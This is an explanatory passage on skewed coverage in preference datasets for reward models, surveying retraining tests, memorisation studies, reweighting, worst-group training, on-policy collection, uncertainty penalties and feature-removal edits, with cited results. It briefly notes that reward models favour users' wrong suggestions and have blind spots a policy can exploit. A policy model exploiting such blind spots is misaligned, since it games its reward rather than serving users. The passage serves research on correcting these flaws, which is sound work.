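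Two models can also agree with each other against the human labels. In the study by Revel and colleagues, the later reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs. The researchers compared its choices with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained separately. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human label 86% of the time when both the earlier and the later reward model did, but only 34% of the time when both contradicted it. Some of those labels may be wrong, and Revel and colleagues think that noise in the dataset is partly responsible. But the models could also have learned the same mistaken standard of helpfulness, and their agreement fits both explanations equally well.

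### Retraining on a different mix

None of these tests shows that skew caused a particular judgment, because label errors, the labellers' tastes or pretraining could have produced the same scores. The decisive test is to change the mix of situations, keep every label the same, and retrain the reward model from the same starting point.

In the invented example, the developer would give more weight to the pairs with false claims, which would change the crude reward model's best fit.

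| Weight of pairs with a false claim | Score advantage of agreeing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.85 |

The verdict depends entirely on the mix. A reward model that had learned to distinguish true claims from false ones would give nearly the same scores in every row. In the example with label errors, agreement would keep its advantage because there are no false claims to give more weight to.

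Developers have to resample by situation, not by which answer won. If they balanced the number of pairs won by agreement and by correction, the advantage would fall to zero for both the skewed dataset and the mislabelled one, and the test couldn't distinguish them. They also need several training runs with each mix, because scores vary somewhat by chance. Every run should use the same test pairs, preferably made by rewriting one feature.

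Procaccia and colleagues' Paris experiment and Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments come close to this test, but the researchers already knew what to vary. With an ordinary preference dataset, researchers have to work that out from the earlier audits.

A verdict that changes with the mix is sensitive to coverage, but the test doesn't show which mix is right, because that depends on how the system will be used. Giving more weight to rare pairs also increases the effect of any wrong labels among them. In the balanced version of the example, each of the 10 pairs with a false claim counts nine times as much as before relative to the others, so one wrong label among them distorts the result far more. If a behaviour never occurs in a certain situation, there is nothing to resample and the developer has to collect new data.

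### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues also retrained reward models many times, in their case to find out which preference pairs a model can predict from the rest of the data and which it has to memorise. They used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users) and the English part of Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs from 770 users). For each dataset, they trained the same model on 25 different subsets, with each pair included in 20 and left out of five. They kept each user's pairs together, so a model couldn't learn about a left-out pair from the same person's other choices.

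For each pair, they calculated its *counterfactual memorisation*:

average P(correct) with the pair in training − average P(correct) without it

P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the user preferred. Suppose P(correct) for a pair of answers averages 90% when the pair is in the training data and 30% when it isn't. That difference of 60 percentage points indicates strong memorisation, because the model gets the pair right only after training on it, and the rest of the data point the other way. If the averages are 95% and 93%, training on the pair made little difference. Most pairs had high probabilities in both cases, and few were strongly memorised.

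To explain the differences, the researchers recorded 84 features of each answer, such as its length, its tone and whether it refused, as well as details about the users and the chatbots. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation from this information. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

In PRISM, the most important factor was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models never received the chatbots' names but apparently detected their styles, and they used the styles of the chatbots that users liked best overall as a proxy feature for quality. As a result, they often misjudged pairs in which a less popular chatbot gave the better answer, unless they had trained on those pairs.

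In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers, one of the important factors was who the users were. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up about 14% of users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' command of English or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of this group through its prompts and preferences. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't show which matters.

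Length and compliance had the effect one would expect from a skewed dataset. The reward models predicted unseen pairs well when the preferred answer was the longer or more complex one, and poorly when it was the shorter one. In PRISM, many of the most strongly memorised pairs had very brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs in which users preferred compliance with the request, but had to memorise those in which users preferred a refusal. Sycophancy had little effect overall, but the models did markedly worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

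The strength of users' preferences also mattered. When a user strongly preferred one answer, the reward models became very confident about the pair after training on it, but were hardly better at predicting such pairs when they hadn't seen them. Verhoeven and colleagues think this wastes capacity that would be better used on close or controversial comparisons. The training objective for PRISM may have encouraged this, because it required a wider score gap for stronger preferences. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective had no such requirement.

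Strong memorisation can help developers find pairs that contradict a reward model's general rule. Some of these may be valid examples of rare behaviour, but mislabelled pairs would also be strongly memorised, because the rest of the data contradict them too. Someone would have to read the pairs to tell them apart. The study doesn't test whether a different mix of responses in the training data would change the reward models' judgments. It made its subsets by leaving out random groups of users, so the proportions of short answers and refusals stayed roughly constant.

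The reward models were small, built on a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version three times as large, with fewer training runs. The larger model memorised slightly more, but its results correlated strongly with those of the smaller one and led to the same conclusions. The researchers don't extend these conclusions to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

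The reward models in the study trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one. Developers usually stop after a single pass, so their reward models probably memorise less. Estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was missing from only five training runs. The links between features and memorisation are correlations.

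## Correcting skewed coverage

Before correcting a skewed dataset, a developer has to decide what mix of cases it should have. The obvious choice is to match the mix in actual use, but the developer could also give every kind of case equal weight, or weight each kind by the harm a mistake would do. These choices can produce different verdicts, for example in the crude reward model described earlier, which registers only whether an answer agrees with or corrects the user. Suppose 10% of its training pairs contain a false claim, 20% of users' claims are false in practice, and a mistake about a false claim does ten times as much harm as a mistake about a true one.

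| Target mix | Weight of pairs with a false claim | Score advantage of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Data as collected | 10% | 2.2 |
| Mix in use | 20% | 1.4 |
| Equal weight | 50% | 0 |
| Weight by harm | 71% | −0.9 |

The labels are correct in every row, but each target has a weakness. Matching the mix of situations in use keeps the average error low, but rare situations still get few examples, however serious they are. Weighting categories equally makes the result depend on how they are drawn, since splitting one category in two doubles its total weight. Weighting by harm requires estimates of harm, which preference labels don't provide.

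For a reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones, the target mix mainly determines which cases it learns most accurately.

Some researchers give each group of people a guarantee instead of choosing a single mix. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares how well a policy serves each named group with the best result that any fixed way of choosing answers could give that group. Latham and Moharrami maximise the welfare of the whole target population but require a minimum level for protected groups. Both methods require someone to name the groups, and Latham and Moharrami's also requires someone to set the minimum.

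### Reweighting existing examples

The cheapest correction changes how much each existing pair counts. Its *importance weight* is

weight = share of its type in the target mix / share of its type in the data

and the training program multiplies the pair's loss by this weight. Deleting examples, as OpenAI did with creature words, amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues use for near-duplicate answers follow the same principle, with an even spread over possible answers as the target.

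Uneven weights make the results noisier. Statisticians measure this cost with the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Suppose a dataset has 950 common examples and 50 rare ones, and the developer wants both types to count equally. Each common example gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each rare one gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 190, so the weighted average loss is about as noisy as a plain average over 190 examples, if losses vary equally within the two types. Raising the rare type's share of the total weight to only 20% reduces the effective sample size much less, to about 680.

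The effective sample size equals the number of examples divided by C², where C is Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. Here C is about 2.3.

Weights also add no information about the rare type, which still has only 50 examples. A wrong label among them now counts 19 times as much as one among the common examples. Weights can't help with a type that has no examples.

*PAFO* measured how extra weight affects users with unusual tastes. In the DSP dataset, 85% of users had one of two majority preference types and the other 15% had one of three minority types. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

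| Reward model | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With information about the user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| The same, with further training on the minority only | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Extra weight raised accuracy for the minority by three points and lowered it for the majority by two. Identifying the user to the reward model raised minority accuracy by 38 points, with almost no loss for the majority. This fits the earlier argument that shares of the data matter most when a model can't distinguish the cases. In a second dataset, Personal-LLM, extra weight raised accuracy for both groups, from 70.3% to 73.3% for the minority and from 89.3% to 90.1% for the majority, so the trade-off between groups isn't inevitable.

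*PAFO* proposes training a specialist reward model for each group, then training a single model to reproduce each specialist's score differences on its own group's pairs. On DSP, the single model's accuracy was 78.7% for the majority and 74.5% for the minority, well below the minority specialist's 82.7%. The method requires group labels only during training, but it requires information about the user afterwards.

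Weights can also correct data that a learner chose for itself, as in the hot stove effect. Dividing each reward by the learner's probability of choosing that option removes the bias on average. However, this fails if the learner chooses without randomness, and the estimates are very noisy in small samples. Chen, Gao and Xiong (2021), in *Debiasing Samples from Online Learning Using Bootstrap*, propose simulating the learner instead. They treat the observed averages as the true values, rerun the same learner many times on simulated rewards, and measure how far its estimates fall short of those values. They then add the shortfall to the original estimates.

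Chen and colleagues tested the correction on a learner that favoured options with high averages but gave a bonus to those it had seldom tried. After 100 rounds, the learner's estimate for the worse of two options averaged 0.66, against a true value of 1. The correction raised this to 0.86. It also raised the estimate for the better option from 1.47 to its true value of 1.50. In some other tests, the method overcorrected slightly. Each correction used 1,000 simulated runs, which is easy with two options but impractical if each run means training a large language model.

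### Training for the worst-off group

Importance weights stay fixed during training, so they can't respond if one group turns out to be harder to learn than another. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, let the weights change. They adapted an existing method for training on the worst-off group to DPO. Training looks for the policy that minimises

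largest loss = maximum over groups g of (average DPO loss on group g's pairs)

After each sampled pair, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that pair's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore have more influence on the next updates. The algorithm also adjusts for group size, so that small groups aren't disadvantaged by being sampled less often. The policy receives a description of the group with each prompt, so it can learn different answers for different groups.

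In simulations with two groups of equal size, importance weights based on group size had no effect, since there was no imbalance to correct. Training for the worst-off group still reduced the largest loss, because one group's preferences were harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, to match survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their algorithm shifted weight towards two countries and improved the worst group's results. Going by the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. The model had already done worst on both before preference training, so a lack of preference data probably didn't cause its poor results there.

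Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little benefit when groups are balanced and about equally difficult. It can also reduce average performance, so they provide a setting that controls how much the method prioritizes the worst-performing group over the average.

A later test found almost no benefit. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, sorted preference pairs about emotional texts into six groups by the similarity of their prompts and answers, then changed each group's share of the data between training and testing. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

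| Language model | Ordinary DPO | Training for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.15% | 76.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.44% | 83.39% |

Jian and Yang had more success with a combined method, which raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy to 81.65%. Most of this gain seems to have come from a different component, which reached 80.43% on its own. During training, it slightly alters each prompt's internal representation in the direction that most increases the loss, so that the policy also learns to handle nearby prompts.

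The way Jian and Yang drew the groups may explain the weak result, because groups of similar texts don't necessarily differ in what people prefer. Suppose the developer of the crude reward model sorts its pairs by topic, and 10% of users' claims are false in every topic. Reweighting the topics doesn't change that 10%, so agreeing keeps its 2.2-point advantage. Training for the worst-off group can correct a skew between groups but not one that every group shares.

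Drawing finer groups also has a drawback, because it can make the smallest group smaller. Jian and Yang's theoretical limit on the policy's error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that group's size, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many examples in the group.

Noisy labels cause a different failure because they limit how low a group's loss can go. Suppose careless labelling makes 30% of one group's labels wrong at random, while only 5% are wrong in another group, and the true preferences are unanimous. The lowest achievable average loss is 0.61 for the careless group and 0.20 for the careful one. The careless group therefore determines the largest loss, and a model could predict the careful group's labels with only 55% confidence, instead of the correct 95%, without increasing it. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest it could reach would avoid this, as minimax-regret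 training does for game levels, but someone would have to estimate that lowest loss.

Jian and Yang handle label noise separately, by training against the worst case in which a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong. This adds a penalty of ρ times the score gap whenever the policy favours the chosen answer. The best gap for a pair with a single label is then log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 points if ρ is 5%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. In tests, every method lost accuracy as more labels were deliberately reversed. Jian and Yang's method did best when there were many reversals and these targeted the pairs with the largest score gaps. When the reversals were random, a method designed for random errors did better.

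### Collecting the missing comparisons

Collecting new data can add information, which reweighting existing data can't do. In the dataset with 950 common and 50 rare examples, collecting another 900 rare ones would give both types equal shares, as reweighting does, but would also shrink the random error in the rare type's score by a factor of more than four. If the developer knows which feature is causing trouble, rewriting existing answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is a cheap way to produce suitable pairs.

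A developer who doesn't know exactly which pairs are missing can let the reward model help to choose them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label provides about a feature's weight is

σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)) × (difference in the feature)²

where d is the difference between the two answers' scores. A label is worth most when the result is hard to predict. At a difference of 3 points, it provides less than a fifth as much information as at 0. It provides none at all if the answers don't differ in the feature. *Active selection* therefore looks for pairs with an uncertain result that differ in features the existing data measure badly. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe it as part of a move from fixed preference datasets to adaptive ones.

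A result may be uncertain because people disagree rather than because data are missing. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data are unlikely to remove this kind of uncertainty. If labellers are evenly split between two answers, the pair will look just as uncertain after a thousand labels. Disagreement between reward models trained on different samples is a better sign of missing data, because it shrinks as labels accumulate.

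Active selection also changes the mix of compared answers, which can change how other answers rank, as with the blunt and hedged answers in the earlier example.

Another option is to have the current policy write the new answers. In *on-policy DPO*, the policy writes a batch of answer pairs, a labeller compares the answers in each pair, a DPO update changes the policy, and the updated policy writes the next batch. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can require far fewer labels than a fixed dataset.

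If the starting policy seldom gives the kinds of answers that training is aiming for, most of its pairs provide little information about those answers, however many it writes. With on-policy collection, a large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target. The policy's next batch then contains more of the relevant answers, so each label is more useful and the next update is more accurate.

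To compare the two approaches, Kim and colleagues calculate how many labels each needs to bring the error in the policy's parameters below ε. Their formulas use R, a limit on how far the target policy can be from the starting policy, and C, which measures how poorly policies within that distance can cover the target's answers. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers are

fixed data: at least C / ε², in the worst case

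on-policy data: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

Poor coverage multiplies the total number of labels needed to reach a small error with a fixed dataset, but only a logarithmic term with on-policy data. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels for fixed data and about 3,900 for on-policy data. The formulas omit constants that can be large, so these figures show only how the number of labels grows.

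The result depends on several conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and reflect the true preferences. With a biased labeller, the policy learns the labeller's preferences.
- The policy can adjust its answers only through a weighted sum of known features, and some setting of the weights gives the target policy.
- The target policy's answers vary in every feature.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with C.

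The last condition separates this result from the narrowing described earlier, in which models trained on small groups of answers lost rare correct solutions. If a batch is too small to include the relevant answers, the next policy may not cover them any better. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting most labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when the policy needs precision. In their experiments on language models, on-policy DPO did better than DPO on fixed data.

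On-policy DPO can fill gaps in the answers to common prompts, but it doesn't change the mix of prompts, so situations that users seldom raise stay rare. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed design that chooses both prompts and answers. They calculate the design before training to minimise the largest uncertainty about any answer's score. If each behaviour type had a separate feature, all types would get equal shares. With this design, two rounds are in theory enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on C. The calculation requires a known set of features and has to cover every possible prompt.

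On-policy collection also requires labelling new answers throughout training. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI system instead. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI labeller's judgments can lead to overfitting.

### Penalising uncertain scores

If new labels are too expensive, a developer can make training more cautious about scores that rest on little data. One way is to train several reward models and use

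penalised score = average score − k × spread of the scores

where k is a constant that the developer chooses and the spread is the standard deviation across the models.

In an earlier example, people preferred answers with a certain behaviour 60% of the time, which gives a score of 0.41. Reward models trained on different samples would typically differ by about 0.46 points with 20 comparisons and by about 0.05 with 2,000. If k is 1, the penalty subtracts this full difference, so the score becomes −0.05 with 20 comparisons and 0.36 with 2,000. After policy training with β = 0.1, the odds of the behaviour fall by 40% with 20 comparisons and rise about 36-fold with 2,000. Without the penalty, they would rise 58-fold in both cases.

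The penalty on uncertainty protects against rare behaviour that the reward models overrate, but it just as strongly suppresses rare behaviour that people actually like. The policy then produces fewer examples of this behaviour, which could have corrected its score, as in the hot stove effect. A developer can avoid this by giving a bonus to behaviour with uncertain scores while collecting data, and applying the penalty only when training the final policy.

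Like any test based on disagreement, the penalty misses mistakes that all the reward models share. Oprea and Bâra note in their review of earlier work that ensembles are more reliable on unfamiliar data but still have blind spots that a policy can exploit.

### Removing a feature from the reward model

Developers can also edit a finished reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this by removing a direction from its internal representation. They start with pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as the presence of "I'm not entirely sure". For each answer, they record the list of numbers, h, from which the reward model calculates its score. The average h of the answers with the feature, minus the average h of those without it, gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. The edited model replaces h with

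h − α × (p·h) × p

p·h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the edit removes this component completely, so answers that differ only along p get the same score. The method needs no new preference labels or retraining.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. To study length, they had a language model write correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then made the correct ones much longer. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long answers. Several newer ones favoured short answers, so a lengthened correct answer could score below a shorter incorrect one. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the original length bias had gone too far. The edit reduced both biases. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61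 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model.

The reward models also penalised hedging. Adding an expression of doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one. After the edit, they tended to favour the direct version when they could identify the right answer and the hesitant version when they couldn't. Fein and colleagues also found that the order of answer options affected the scores, and the edit clearly reduced this effect in three of the five models.

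Overall accuracy changed little. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before the edits, 70.1% after the edit for hedging and 69.3% after all three edits. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do no significant harm, but their statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on RewardBench 2's public ranking. The measured drop of 0.8 points is therefore stronger evidence than the test result that the edits do little harm.

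An edit can also be too strong. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model favoured and its ability to identify the right answer. For one Qwen-based model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at an edit strength of α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For a Llama-based model, α = 1 lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer therefore has to tune the strength for each model.

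The method did not cleanly correct sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement lowered this rate but also made the models worse in other ways, such as by making them less likely to favour users' correct suggestions. The representation of agreement apparently overlaps with information that the reward model needs to recognise a good answer.

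Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to the style of particular language models in the same category. They compared the reward models' scores with how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They consider this bias hard to remove because style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

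Like adding ties, the edit at full strength aims to give a feature no weight, even where people care about it. The edit may also shift the problem elsewhere, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did in reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues tested the edited models by having them select the best of 64 answers. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. They didn't train a policy on the edited scores, and it was in policy training that the length penalty's side effects had appeared.

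### Comparing the corrections

These methods differ most in how much a developer must already know about the skew. On-policy collection and uncertainty penalties can work without the developer naming a feature or group, while the others require someone to have described the problem correctly.

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Skew that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | The type of each pair and the target mix | Noisier results | Cases with no examples |
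| Training for the worst-off group | The group each pair belongs to | Lower average performance, sensitivity to noisy labels | Skew inside groups |
| Targeted or active collection | The missing cases, or the features to measure | New labels | Cases outside the chosen features |
| On-policy collection | No details of the gap, but a reliable labeller | Labelling throughout training | Rare prompts |
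| Uncertainty penalty | No details of the gap, but varied reward models | Several reward models, suppression of good rare behaviour | Errors that the models share |
| Removing a direction | The feature, with pairs that isolate it | Tuning for each model, a small loss of accuracy | Features that overlap with quality, such as agreement |
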